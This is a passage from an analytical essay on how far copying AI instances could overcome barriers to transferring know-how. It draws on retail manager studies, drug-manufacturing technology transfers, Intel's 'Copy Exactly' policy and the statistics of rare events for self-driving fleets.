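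Lack of motivation was already a weak barrier among people, and copying AI instances should weaken it further. The unit sharing a practice would not have to lend out its best workers or interrupt its operations to train others. A new copy would have no routine of its own to give up. But the people who decide whether to install it could still resist, particularly if it threatened their jobs.

Retention is harder to judge because its statistical weight was negative, which would mean that units better at retaining practices had more trouble. Szulanski attributes this to surveying the units only four to eight months after they began using the new practice, when those good at keeping routines were probably still keeping their old ones. A company can replace an AI model's old weights entirely, and the new ones won't fade as the pizza stores' knowledge did. The model can still lose skills if developers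 train it further on other work.

Copying would help less with the three remaining minor barriers. It cannot show that a practice works or make a distrusted source reliable, and a badly organised company can obstruct software as easily as it obstructs people. A company could at least test an unproven practice on a few instances before installing it everywhere.

Causal ambiguity is the most difficult barrier to assess, because copying removes only part of it. A company can copy a skilled instance without knowing why it is skilled, just as a chain can copy a template. This is a real advantage over trying to describe what good workers do. Metcalfe, Sollaci and Syverson (2023), in *Managers and Productivity in Retail*, studied thousands of stores belonging to two large retailers, one American and one British. Head office set most of the practices, and managers moved between stores, so Metcalfe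 and colleagues could separate the part of a store's sales per worker that followed the manager from the part that stayed with the store:

log(sales per worker) = store effect + manager effect + month effect + unexplained remainder

Managers accounted for 25% to 35% of the variation. In the largest groups of stores linked by shared managers, replacing a manager at the 10th percentile with one at the 90th raised productivity by between 22% and 82%. But Metcalfe and colleagues could explain little of what made a manager good. Tenure, gender and wages had no statistically significant connection with manager quality. If an AI system were as good at the job as a good manager, the retailer could put a copy in every store without first learning what makes a manager good.

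The store effects, however, explained more of the variation than the managers did, and they would remain. Some come from local incomes, which no know-how will change. Others might come from a building's layout or its staff's habits, which a skilled manager could change if anyone knew that they mattered. In the warehouse example, copying an AI supervisor to the second site would reproduce everything it had learned at the first, but it would not move the packing benches. Nobody at the first site could warn the second to move them, because nobody there had noticed that their position mattered. An AI agent that moves between offices may have the same trouble with filing systems and unwritten rules.

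### Finding the causes by comparison

A defender of copying could reply that causal ambiguity comes partly from a shortage of data. A warehouse manager knows one or two warehouses well, but one AI system could record every action and result at a thousand. It might find that workers make fewer mistakes at sites where the benches face the supervisor, even if nobody there had suspected it.

Branwen's essay explains why a single company cannot easily identify its own best practices. If its only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt, it gets one bit of information about billions of decisions, from hiring an accountant to choosing a city for its headquarters. The only general solution Branwen sees is to let many companies act differently and find out which survive. That is extremely slow and expensive, and it works only if successful companies can replicate reliably. Copying AIs would make replication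 reliable, and detailed records would provide feedback much sooner than bankruptcy does.

The number of sites this takes depends on the size of the effect. Suppose a company turns the benches round in a randomly chosen half of its *n* warehouses. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of output between warehouses for all other reasons, and *δ* the true effect of the change. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs roughly

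*n* = (5.6 × *σ*/*δ*)²

If *σ* is 30% of average output and turning the benches adds 20%, the test needs about 70 warehouses. If turning them adds only 5%, it needs about 1,100. Using identical instances would remove the differences between managers. If those differences made up 30% of the variance, roughly as in the retail stores, the 1,100 would fall to about 800. The company could reduce the number further by turning the benches back and forth at the same warehouses, so that each site is compared with itself.

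This reply is strong for simple changes that show results quickly, especially in a company with many similar sites. It is weaker where a wrong guess could ruin a batch of medicine or injure someone, because the company can't freely try each alternative. The test also has to include the feature that matters. Twenty features that can each be present or absent allow more than a million combinations, and some features may work only together. A feature can also help half the sites and hurt the other half equally, so its average effect is zero, as with the cars that learned to drive in London and Paris.

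Exact copying also makes practices harder to compare. If every instance works the same way, the records contain no evidence about how other practices would have performed. Human managers provide some of that evidence unintentionally, because their habits and mistakes differ. A company of identical instances would have to create variation deliberately, by having some sites depart from the best practice it knows and accepting worse results at many of those sites while it learns.

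## Why does a production recipe that works at one plant fail at another?

Drug makers regularly run something close to a test of the site objection when they move a working process, and everything they know about it, to a second plant and measure what comes out. They keep far more detailed records than a warehouse or a pizza store. An engineer quoted in Duckett's *What is causing AstraZeneca's vaccine production woes?* says about ten thousand pieces of data go into a single batch of vaccine. Even so, the second plant may make much less of the drug than the first, or a slightly different drug.

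### Making a drug in living cells

A *biological drug* is a protein, vaccine or other treatment that living cells produce. Workers grow the cells in a *bioreactor*, a tank that controls temperature, acidity and oxygen. They then separate the product from the cells, purify it and put it into a stable solution. The *yield* is the amount of usable product from a batch.

Oxford University and the drug company AstraZeneca made their COVID-19 vaccine by growing a virus in tanks of human cells. The virus comes from chimpanzees, cannot multiply in people and carries a gene from the coronavirus. *Manufacturing a chimpanzee adenovirus‐vectored SARS‐CoV‐2 vaccine to meet global needs* (Joe, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) describes the process. Workers add a little of the virus to a tank of cells, and the first cells infected release new virus that infects the rest. About 140 hours after putting the cells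 in the tank, workers burst them open, filter out the debris and catch the virus on a charged membrane. Packing more cells into the tank does not reliably produce more virus, because each cell usually makes less once there are more than about a million per millilitre.

Cells react to small changes in their surroundings. Tim Clayton, one of the engineers Duckett interviewed, said that an error of 0.1 in pH can massively disrupt production. The pH scale is logarithmic, so that is a change of about 26% in acidity. In one process he worked on, the cells stopped producing whenever a badly tuned controller let the temperature rise slightly too far. Another engineer, Peter Dodd, said that British operators round temperature readings up while those in some other countries round them down, and that one degree can give a very different result.

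Larger tanks are also harder to cool and mix. A 2,000-litre tank with the same shape as a 160-litre one holds 12.5 times as much liquid but is only about 2.3 times as wide and tall, so it has less than half as much wall per litre to remove heat through. Acid, nutrients and oxygen take longer to spread through the larger tank, so cells in different parts of it live in different conditions. Faster stirring reduces these differences but can damage the cells.

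The conditions can alter the product as well as the yield. Cells attach chains of sugar to many of the proteins they make, and the sugar pattern depends partly on how the cells grow. So two plants can follow the same written recipe and end up with proteins that behave differently in the body.

### How a company transfers a process

A technology transfer starts with documents. *Industry-defined opportunities for advancing big data capabilities in biopharmaceutical manufacturing* (Hart, Kedia and colleagues, 2026) lists procedures, equipment specifications, raw material properties, laboratory tests and process control plans. The sending company knows what the process needs and the receiving plant knows what its equipment can do, so the two have to work through the details together and agree on changes wherever the process does not fit the plant. The paper drew on workshops with people from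 across the industry, who complained of incompatible data formats and of tacit knowledge that companies lose when experienced staff leave.

Engineers next need a cheap way to experiment, because testing every setting in full-sized tanks is not feasible, as Kochanowski and Malphettes (2013) explain in *Technology transfer and scale down model development strategy for biotherapeutics*. Companies instead build a small version of the process that behaves like the large one, then vary the temperature, nutrients and timing to find out which settings matter. The results are reliable only to the extent that the small tank resembles the large one.

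The plant then makes full-scale trial batches, known as *engineering runs*, to catch problems that did not appear at small scale. Regulators do not require these runs, but according to *Recommended Best Practices for Lyophilization Validation*, which deals with freeze-drying, companies perform them to reduce the risk of failure in the official batches that follow. Some save money by using a placebo, but a liquid without the drug may dry differently.

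The plant has to make official *qualification batches*, often three, to show that it can make the product reliably under commercial conditions. The company must also show that the new product is comparable to the old one. The principles for this are in Q5E, *Comparability of Biotechnological/Biological Products Subject to Changes in Their Manufacturing Process* (2006), a guideline from ICH, a body in which regulators and drug companies agree on technical standards. Comparable products need not be identical, but the company has to know enough about any differences to be confident that they will not make the drug less safe or effective. A European Medicines Agency guideline (EMA, 2007) describes a sequence that begins with laboratory studies of quality and adds animal or human studies only if necessary.

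Transferring a process can take a long time even under favourable conditions. Clayton helped set up a second site in Switzerland, 30 km from the first. The staff spoke the same language, the buildings were ready, and the company moved over bioreactors that were already in use. The company had been running the process for ten years, but the transfer still took a year. If such a process takes five years to develop, *s*, the adjustment for one site, is a fifth of *T*, the original learning. In the earlier example of a thousand sites, *s* was only a hundredth of *T*. However, the one-year figure is one engineer's recollection, and it may include regulatory work as well as learning.

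### One vaccine, many plants

The transfer of the Oxford vaccine's production process was one of the fastest on record. Its developers planned to "franchise" the vaccine, with many countries making large amounts from the same recipe, which nobody had tried with a brand-new vaccine, according to Medical Xpress (2021). Joe and colleagues had a promising method in a 30-millilitre flask in January 2020 and a 200-litre batch by April. The first 1,000-litre batch followed in September, and the billionth dose in July 2021. By then the process was running in many countries, and it eventually reached plants in 12 countries on five continents, according to *Accelerated and intensified manufacturing of an adenovirus‐vectored vaccine*.

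Much of this speed came from redesigning the process to suit ordinary plants. Joe and colleagues removed a filtration step that would have been awkward at large scale. They also cut the starter virus needed per batch by a factor of more than thirty, so that one 200-litre batch of starter could supply the whole world. They chose disposable equipment and standard steps that many factories could already handle, and checked that purification worked at a wide range of flow rates.

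They also did things in parallel that companies normally do in sequence. Several plants began buying and testing equipment before the recipe was final. Because the pandemic prevented most site visits, the plants worked from shared documents as far as possible. A central laboratory kept studying the process after production started, using samples from several plants, and found better ways to grow the cells, break them open and store material between steps. This was the kind of pooled learning Hinton describes, but through people and documents instead of weights.

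The yields nevertheless differed widely. AstraZeneca's chief executive, Pascal Soriot, said that the best plant got three times as much vaccine from a batch as the worst, according to DW's *AstraZeneca's complex EU supply chain* (2021). A Belgian plant belonging to the contract manufacturer Novasep had particular trouble. In early 2021, AstraZeneca told the EU to expect only about half of the 80 million doses it had promised for the first quarter. Soriot said that British plants had had similar problems but had already solved them because Britain signed its contract three months earlier. If so, the Belgian plant still had to solve its own problems after the British plants had solved similar ones.

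Thermo Fisher, which bought the plant in January 2021, disputed part of this account, saying that it had made every dose its contract required, as Guarascio reported for Reuters. AstraZeneca may therefore have promised more than it had arranged to buy. Output also recovered quickly, which shows that even a threefold gap in yield can be temporary. By February, an EU official was saying that the plant's capacity had increased "drastically", according to Fierce Pharma's *Amid AstraZeneca supply kerfuffle, Belgian plant blamed for shortfalls 'drastically' boosts capacity*.

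*How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race* (King, 2024) describes how Novavax moved its protein vaccine to several very different factories, which then made it with varying yields and purity. Novavax had never brought a vaccine to market and had sold its only plant in 2019. It announced about 90% efficacy in June 2021, but the EMA and the World Health Organization did not authorise the vaccine until December, relying on data from a single manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India. King attributes most of the delays to manufacturing and quality problems.

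Other companies avoided larger equipment. Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine depends on a delicate step that wraps genetic material in tiny fat droplets. The companies had no time to develop a bigger mixer, so they ran many existing ones side by side. Moderna and its contract manufacturer Lonza added identical production modules, which made each transfer less risky, but they ran short of skilled workers, and some deliveries to the EU were late. Copied experts would have helped with that shortage, at least in jobs that did not require manual work.

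### When the new plant makes a different drug

A plant can get a good yield and still be unable to sell what it makes. In 2006, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Genzyme's Myozyme, an enzyme for the rare muscle disorder Pompe disease, based on material made in 160-litre tanks. European regulators approved it the same year based on material from 2,000-litre tanks. Genzyme soon needed the larger tanks to meet American demand too, but in 2008 the FDA decided that the enzyme made in them was a new drug and needed its own clinical data. Chemistry World's *Genzyme's Myozyme knocked back after scale-up* explains that the two versions carried different sugars, which help muscle tissue take up the enzyme. Hundreds of patients outside the United States were already using the larger-scale version.

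Genzyme had completed a trial with the 2,000-litre material and expected approval by the end of 2008. In November 2009, the FDA said that Genzyme had to correct deficiencies at its Allston plant before approval, according to Genzyme (2009). The FDA approved a larger-scale version, named Lumizyme, in 2010, but only for patients aged 8 and over. In August 2014, it extended the approval to all patients and declared Lumizyme and Myozyme "chemically and biochemically comparable" (BioCentury, *FDA approves Lumizyme for infantile Pompe's, says comparable to Myozyme*, 2014). According to the EMA, a further clinical study was meant to provide evidence that Lumizyme from 4,000-litre tanks was comparable to the 160-litre product.

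Genzyme knew how to make the drug in large tanks by 2006, so little of this eight-year delay was due to missing production skill. American and European regulators had judged the same material differently, even though they had agreed on common guidelines by 2005. The FDA still had good reason to question the material, because nobody could tell from the sugars alone whether patients would do worse, and experience with bioreactors could not have settled that.

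Efalizumab, an antibody for psoriasis, raised a similar question. Its production moved from XOMA to Genentech during the final clinical trials, so some patients received XOMA's version and others received Genentech's. The FDA asked for a study comparing the two, which Coghill reported would delay the application by about six months. In that study, Genentech's version reached slightly higher concentrations in the blood, according to BioCentury's *Xanelim*. BioWorld reported that the difference was large enough to fail the statistical test of comparability that the companies had set in advance. The companies had planned to apply in late 2001, and the FDA approved the drug in October 2003.

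In this case, missing knowledge and the need for proof were hard to separate. Changing the manufacturer altered how the drug behaved in the body, and the companies learned this only by giving it to people. If they had understood the process better, they might have prevented the difference, but they would still have needed a study to show that the drug behaved the same.

The delay at Halix, AstraZeneca's Dutch supplier, seems to have come more from proving to the regulator that the plant could make the vaccine properly than from making it. DW reported on 2 February 2021 that the Halix plant was already producing the vaccine. The EMA approved the plant on 26 March, according to Medical Xpress (2021), more than seven weeks later. Some of that time may have gone into preparing the application rather than reviewing it.

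### Intel's "Copy Exactly"

Drug companies using contract manufacturers have to work with whatever equipment those manufacturers own. Intel builds its own factories, so it can try to remove the differences between plants. Under its "Copy Exactly" policy, engineers match details as small as the number of bends in a pipe. They do this because chips go through so many interacting steps that nobody can be sure which details are harmless. In one case, the length of a cooling hose had a catastrophic effect. Firms copying their own best practices face the same causal ambiguity.

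Managers resisted the policy. In a Stanford talk published by STVP (2024), Craig Barrett recalls telling 21 senior managers, when he ran Intel's manufacturing, that every factory would use the same recipe and equipment. This took away much of their authority, and one of them asked whether they could vote on it. Barrett said they could, but that he had 22 votes.

Intel's engineers compare factories at four levels: the gases, temperatures and other inputs to each machine, the result of each step, small test structures, and the finished chips. If something fails to match, they look for the cause instead of adjusting another setting to compensate, because the adjustment might disrupt something they are not measuring. In one transfer, a typing error in a recipe caused a subtle fault in the chips' metal wiring. Because almost everything else was identical, the engineers had only two possible causes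 to check and found the error within a week.

*The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2004) compares Intel's yields before and after the company adopted the copy-exactly policy. In the last generation of chips without it, yields dropped when production moved to new factories. In a later generation with it, new factories continued from the development factory's yields. The comparison covers one company and two different technologies, and Intel's foundation partly funded the research, but the pattern is what one would expect if small, unnoticed differences between factories had been causing the losses.

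Exact copying also requires factories to buy the machines that the development team used, even when better ones are available. A marketing director at an equipment supplier said that Intel used "some of the oldest equipment in the business". Most of Intel's competitors knew about the policy and chose to change their processes much sooner.

Terwiesch and Xu built a mathematical model to find out when a company should freeze its recipe. In simplified notation, the company's knowledge of how to run the current recipe is

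*K* = *K*₀ + *a* × (learning effort so far) − *b* × (recipe changes so far)

Here *K*₀ is initial knowledge, *a* is the rate of learning, and *b* is how much each change disrupts what has been learned. Yield, *y*, rises with knowledge, *K*, but by less and less. If making a unit costs *c*, each unit good enough to sell costs *c*/*y*. A recipe change lowers both *c* and *y*.

Suppose making a unit costs $10 and the yield is 50%, so each good unit costs $20. A change that cuts the cost of making a unit to $9 but lowers the yield to 40% raises the cost of a good unit to $22.50. Later, when the yield is 90%, the same change might lower the yield only to 85%, and the cost of a good unit would fall from $11.11 to $10.59. So the company is better off waiting to make the change, even if the change is free.

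In the model, a freeze on process changes is most valuable when the company starts with little knowledge, learns slowly or has a process that small changes easily disrupt. It is also more valuable when the product's life is short and demand grows fast, because early losses then matter more. When Terwiesch and Xu lowered the starting knowledge in their numerical example, the best plan was to make no changes for the first two periods and invest heavily in learning.

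The model covers one factory and assumes that the company knows how disruptive each change will be. It therefore explains why a company might delay improvements, but not why it should copy a pipe bend that may not matter. It also suggests that if copied experts raised *K*₀, a new plant could start adapting its recipe sooner. How far they raised it would depend on how much of their knowledge was about the recipe rather than the old plant.

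### What a copied expert could shorten

Copying skill would likewise save only part of the time a drug transfer takes. An AI system that had mastered the process at the first plant could be copied to the second with its tacit knowledge intact, which would prevent many misunderstandings between the two teams. The copy would still have to find out how the new plant differed and wait for cells to grow.

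| Stage | What a copied expert could shorten | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Explaining the process | Checking the new plant's equipment and materials |
| Small-scale model | Choosing and interpreting experiments | Growing cells for each experiment |
| Engineering runs | Diagnosing poor batches | Making each full-scale batch |
| Qualification batches | Planning and record-keeping | Making the required number of batches |
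| Comparability | Analysing results and writing the application | Any human study, and the regulator's review |

Waiting for cells to grow can take up much of the schedule. Clayton said that engineers looking for the cause of a low yield have to work through the possible factors one at a time. If each attempt needs a 140-hour culture, ten attempts in a row take about two months, even for an expert that needs no time to think. An expert would therefore save more time by guessing the cause on the second attempt than by thinking faster. Running small tanks side by side would also speed up the search, provided that they behaved like the large one.

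Some failures have more to do with discipline than with know-how. At a Maryland plant owned by Emergent BioSolutions, poor quality control led to cross-contamination, and 75 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine had to be discarded, according to King. Copied experts might prevent such mistakes by watching every step, if managers acted on their warnings.

### Can machine learning carry a process across?

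Existing machine-learning models do much narrower jobs than a plant expert. Many estimate the concentrations of sugar and waste products in the tank. An instrument shines a laser into the culture, and the model calculates the concentrations from the scattered light, known as a Raman spectrum. This saves workers from taking samples, but the conversion a model learns on one batch may be wrong for the next.

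*Learning From Limited Data and Feedback for Cell Culture Process Monitoring* (2025) tested such models by training them on one batch and evaluating them on another. In one set of experiments, every run used a 5-litre tank, but the models still transferred with limited success because the cells and nutrient mixtures differed between runs. Those differences changed the measured light spectrum, so the same spectrum could indicate different concentrations. A method that penalises complicated models performed best for six of the nine quantities measured, which suggests that extra complexity can make a model fit the peculiarities of its first batch too closely.

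Models that keep learning handle new conditions better. *Lessons Learned from Deploying Adaptive Machine Learning Agents with Limited Data* (2025) reports tests in industrial bioreactors, including two runs with completely new nutrients and feeding schedules. Two approaches did particularly well in those runs. Online learning updates the model as measurements arrive, and just-in-time learning builds a new model for each prediction from the most similar past data. Both need some local measurements, which supports the site objection, but both can start using these measurements during the run.

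Transfer learning may also reduce the number of experiments needed to set up a process. The review *Machine Learning Methods for Small Data and Upstream Bioprocessing Applications* (2025) describes a method that carries over knowledge from earlier cell lines and processes. In simulated cell cultures, it was about as accurate as the usual way of designing experiments but needed as few as a quarter as many experiments. The simulations leave out many problems that occur in real plants, such as an unfamiliar supplier or a badly tuned controller.

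None of these results shows an AI system moving a complete process from one commercial plant to another. Better algorithms alone may not make this possible, because a model can learn how plants differ only if it has data from several of them. Hart and colleagues report that business and security concerns often make drug companies and their suppliers hesitant to share data. AstraZeneca's partners improved the vaccine process across many plants partly because a central team could study samples from more than one plant.

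## How much experience does it take to meet the rare cases?

Pooling data from many plants or cars helps only with events that have happened to at least one of them. How serious this limit is depends on how quickly new kinds of situation run out as experience grows. Someone deciding whether to trust a machine also needs to know how much experience it takes to show that a dangerous failure is rare. Researchers have studied both questions most closely for driving, but the same mathematics applies to surgery or running a factory.

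### Showing that a failure is rare

Suppose a robot surgeon completes 600 operations without a death. Its true death rate may still be above zero, because a run of good luck can hide a small risk. If each operation independently carries a risk *p*, the chance of *n* operations without a death is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the risk is the value of *p* at which such a perfect record would occur only 5% of the time:

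(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the **rule of three**. After 600 operations without a death, the surgeon's death rate could still be as high as 1 in 200.

Kalra and Paddock, of the American research institute RAND, did this calculation for self-driving cars in their 2016 paper *Driving to Safety*. Human driving in the United States led to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are at least as safe, a company would need to drive them about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death. One death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

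Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, or 60,000 miles a day. A fleet of 4,000 cars driving the same way would cover 2.4 million miles a day.

| What the company wants to show | Miles needed | 100 cars | 4,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury rate no worse than human drivers' (77 per 100 million miles), if no injuries occur | 3.9 million | 65 days | under 2 days |
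| Death rate no worse than human drivers', if no deaths occur | 275 million | 12.5 years | 115 days |
| Death rate to within 20%, if it equals human drivers' | 8.8 billion | 400 years | 10 years |

The mileage in the last row is so high because the company would have to observe about 96 deaths to measure the rate that precisely. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before cars went on sale. A fleet of thousands could feasibly drive the 275 million miles, but many of those cars would probably have to be carrying passengers already. According to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), early deployment might help the cars match human drivers sooner and so save more lives overall, but a public backlash after a crash could stop the industry.

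The calculation also assumes that neither the car nor its pattern of use changes. Jones quotes Lorenzo Strigini on this requirement in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025). A fleet that learns doesn't meet it, because its software is meant to change. If a company with 4,000 cars releases new software every 30 days, each version drives 72 million miles. Driving that far without a death would show only that the version's death rate is below about 4.2 per 100 million miles, nearly four times the human rate. Engineers may have good reasons to think the new version is safer than the old one, but those reasons have to come from evidence other than the new version's mileage.

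### Estimating what is still unseen

A fleet can have a low death rate and still meet new kinds of situation every day. The **unseen share** is the probability that the next situation is of a kind no machine in the fleet has met. Ecologists have a similar problem. In the early 1940s, Alexander Steven Corbet, who had spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya, wanted to know how many new species he would find in another two years.

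The standard solution comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked together on breaking German codes during the Second World War. The **Good–Turing estimate** is

unseen share ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / *n*

where *n* is the number of observations. To see why it works, imagine setting aside one observation at random and asking whether its kind appears among the rest. It is new to the rest only if its kind occurs exactly once in the whole collection. The fraction of observations whose kind occurs only once is therefore a good guide to the chance that the next observation will be new.

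Suppose a fleet records 10,000 unusual events and sorts them into 660 kinds, of which 440 have occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next unusual event will be of a new kind is 440/10,000, or about one in 23. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2014) also gives a formula for how many new kinds to expect if the fleet doubles its data. It applies when the frequencies of rare kinds roughly follow a *power law*, falling in proportion to some power of the kind's rank. In this example, the formula gives about 390 new kinds in the next 10,000 events, more than half as many as the fleet has already recorded.

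These estimates assume that observations are independent. Ben-Hamou and colleagues note that this may be unrealistic even for words, since each word in a sentence depends on those before it. Driving has the same problem, because a hundred cars in one snowstorm meet similar events.

*On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2018) gives a new proof that no method can reliably estimate the unseen share to within a small percentage of its true value, however much data it has, without some assumption about how common the rare kinds are. If the frequencies follow a power law, Good–Turing does work, and its percentage error shrinks about as fast as any method's can. A fleet operator who wants an estimate this accurate therefore has to assume something about the events the fleet has not seen.

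### How quickly the unseen share falls

Rank the kinds of situation from the commonest to the rarest, and suppose that the *k*-th commonest has frequency

*pₖ* = *C* / *k*ᵃ

where *C* makes the frequencies add up to 1. The exponent *a* must be greater than 1 if the list never ends. A larger *a* means that rare kinds make up less of the total.

After *n* situations, the fleet has met kind *k* about *n* × *C*/*k*ᵃ times on average. It has probably met the kinds for which this number is above 1 and missed most of those for which it is below 1. The boundary lies at rank

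*k*\* = (*C* × *n*)^(1/*a*)

The unseen share is roughly the combined frequency of all the kinds beyond *k*\*. Adding up *C*/*k*ᵃ from *k*\* onwards gives about *C* × *k*\*^(1−*a*) / (*a* − 1). Putting in the value of *k*\* shows that

unseen share ∝ *n*^−(1 − 1/*a*)

If *a* is 1.5, the exponent is −1/3. A million times more data then cuts the unseen share only a hundredfold, and halving it takes eight times as much data. The result depends heavily on *a*:

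| *a* | Cut in unseen share from a million times more data | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3.5-fold | 2,048 times as much |
| 1.5 | 100-fold | 8 times as much |
| 2 | 1,000-fold | 4 times as much |
| 3 | 10,000-fold | 2.8 times as much |

In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) derived the same law for a simple program that memorises every example and fails on anything new. His simulations with *a* set to 1.1 and 2 closely matched the predicted exponents. He also found that in the first 20,469 words of a book, a word's frequency was roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so *a* was close to 1, and more than half of the different words appeared only once.

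The value of 1.5 is an assumption for illustration, and Hutter's measurement for words is weak evidence about roads or hospitals. An operator could estimate *a* from its own records. Under a power law, the fraction of known kinds that have occurred exactly once approaches 1/*a* as the data grow. In the example of the 660 kinds, two-thirds have occurred once, so *a* is about 1.5. The estimate would depend on how finely the operator sorts events. If it counts a mattress, a sofa and a ladder on the motorway as three kinds, it will find a longer tail than if it counts them all as obstacles.

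The list of kinds might also be finite. If there were only 1,000 kinds, all equally common, the unseen share after *n* situations would be about e^(−*n*/1000), which is less than one in 20,000 after 10,000 situations. Hutter's book has a limited vocabulary too, so his curve eventually falls faster than the power law predicts. The argument from copying should therefore hold up better for jobs with a limited list of situations, such as work on an enclosed production line, than for jobs on public roads.

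Some rare situations are much more dangerous than common ones, so harm matters as well as frequency. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) uses one exponent, *ζ*, for how quickly kinds of situation become rarer and another, *β*, for how quickly the total error from missing each kind falls. The remaining error then shrinks as *n*^−((*β* − 1)/*ζ*). If every occurrence is equally harmful, *β* and *ζ* both equal *a*, which gives the earlier result.

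Suppose instead that *ζ* is 1.5 but rarer kinds do more harm per occurrence, so that the 10,000th most common kind is ten times as harmful as the most common. If harm rises smoothly with rank, *β* is 1.25, and a million times more data cuts the expected harm from unseen kinds only tenfold. If rare situations were mostly harmless, the same data would help much more than the basic formula predicts.

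### Would the millionth instance learn anything new?

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel guessed that learning from deployment might follow a power law in the number of instances deployed. He offered no derivation, but the law for the unseen share leads to the same pattern if every instance gathers experience at the same rate, because the data collected in a given period is then proportional to the number of instances. With *a* at 1.5, increasing the number of instances from a thousand to a million would cut the unseen share to a tenth. The millionth instance would reduce it by one ten-thousandth as much as the thousandth did.

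One reader of the essay agreed that Patel's millionth consultant might have little left to learn, but said that many jobs have long tails of rare cases. In AI research and physical work, the reader expected even the billionth copy to see important things that all the others had missed. The reader also said that automating a job completely is worth far more than automating 90% or 99% of it, because a person is still needed for whatever isn't automated.

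Both predictions can be true of the same job. In the example with *a* at 1.5, each instance in the larger fleet meets new kinds of case a tenth as often, but there are a thousand times as many instances, so the whole fleet meets them a hundred times as often. A customer who hires one instance may never notice a gap in its skill, while the company that runs a million receives reports of unfamiliar problems every day. Patel's argument is stronger as a point about competition between companies than as a reason to think a system could soon do without human help. Whether it could depends on what happens in the remaining cases.

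### Why rare events teach slowly

So far the calculation has assumed that a system learns a situation by meeting it once. If it needs *m* encounters with each kind, *n* in the calculation becomes *n*/*m*. With *a* at 1.5, a system that needs 1,000 encounters per lesson has ten times as large a share of situations still to learn as one that needs a single encounter. Sharing data between copies does not reduce the number of examples each lesson takes, which is Huszár's objection to Hinton in another form.

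Rare events are also hard to learn from because ordinary data drown them out, a problem Liu and Feng (2022) describe in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. A driving model learns by averaging the weight changes calculated from many moments of driving. Most moments are uneventful and, on average, teach it nothing about avoiding crashes, but each still adds some random noise. If one moment in a million is critical, its useful signal is averaged with noise from all million.

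Liu and Feng show that discarding the ordinary moments leaves the average signal unchanged but greatly reduces the noise. Let *ρ* be the proportion of moments that are critical. If the typical size of the suggested changes is the same in critical and ordinary moments, the variance with all the data is at least 1/*ρ* times the variance with only the critical data. If *ρ* is one in a million, a developer who kept everything would need at least a million times as many samples to get an equally clear signal. Liu and Feng think this assumption of equal size is reasonable early in training, when a network's random starting weights make all its suggested changes noisy. It may be less accurate later.

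To train only on critical moments, someone first has to identify them. The model needs to learn from near misses in which the car did the right thing, as well as from crashes. Much of the recording before a crash may be useless, since nothing dangerous has happened yet. The system must also avoid false alarms. A car that brakes for every plastic bag will rarely hit anything it should have braked for, but people won't want to ride in it.

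Real examples are scarce even on busy roads. *Safety-Critical Learning for Long-Tail Events* (Zimmer et al., 2025) analyses 128 days of recordings from roadside cameras on a motorway in Munich. The software counted 831,969 vehicles and found 120 breakdowns, about one for every 6,900 vehicles. The paper's collection of real high-speed accidents has more than 48,000 labelled frames but only ten crashes, and thousands of frames of one crash do not show a model how other crashes happen.

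### Creating dangerous events on purpose

Developers can simulate rare events or stage them on a test track, rather than wait for them to happen, and then correct for how often they occur on real roads. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously once every million miles, and a self-driving car crashes in 1% of these cases, or once every 100 million miles. Observing 100 such crashes on the road would take about 10 billion miles. Developers could instead simulate 10,000 dangerous cut-ins, record about 100 crashes, and multiply the 1% crash rate by the known frequency of cut-ins to get the same crash rate per mile.

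The test is so much faster because it skips the uneventful miles between cut-ins. The same simulated cut-ins can also serve as training examples. Zimmer and colleagues describe an earlier dataset of 691 simulated accidents generated from official American crash reports. Developers can also turn each real accident into many practice cases by varying the weather and the cars' speeds and positions.

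Newer methods search for the situations in which a car fails, so engineers do not have to choose each one. Feng, Liu and colleagues published one such method, *dense reinforcement learning*, in *Nature* in 2023. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, using rewards and penalties. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites such work as evidence that learning-based methods can actively expose failures. It also proposes giving a driving program continuous feedback on how risky its surroundings are, so it could learn from every close approach instead of waiting for a crash.

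The simulated cut-in test gives the right crash rate only if the developer knows how often cut-ins happen and the simulated drivers behave like real ones. Liu and Feng warn that small errors in modelling dangerous behaviour matter greatly when that behaviour is rare. They also note that the usual methods of deliberate sampling can become exponentially less precise as the number of variables grows. In 2022, this limited most such tests to short scenes with only a few other road users.

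A simulator also cannot produce an object or behaviour that its designers left out. A search program may find an unexpected combination of rain, glare and a stopped lorry, but it will not find a mattress if the simulator contains none. Simulation is therefore most useful for learning to handle dangers that someone already knows about. Real experience, pooled across the fleet, remains the main way to discover other dangers. Once a single vehicle has met a mattress on the road, developers can simulate thousands of similar encounters.

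### Handling situations that no machine has met

A system that understands its surroundings may do the right thing in a situation it has never seen. This is the strongest reply to the long-tail objection. Let *h* be the probability that the system handles a new kind of situation correctly. The chance that the next situation is both new and mishandled is then

failure rate = unseen share × (1 − *h*)

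Raising *h* from 0 to 99% cuts this failure rate a hundredfold. With *a* at 1.5, the same reduction would take a million times as much data. Improving reasoning can therefore reduce failures far more than enlarging the fleet.

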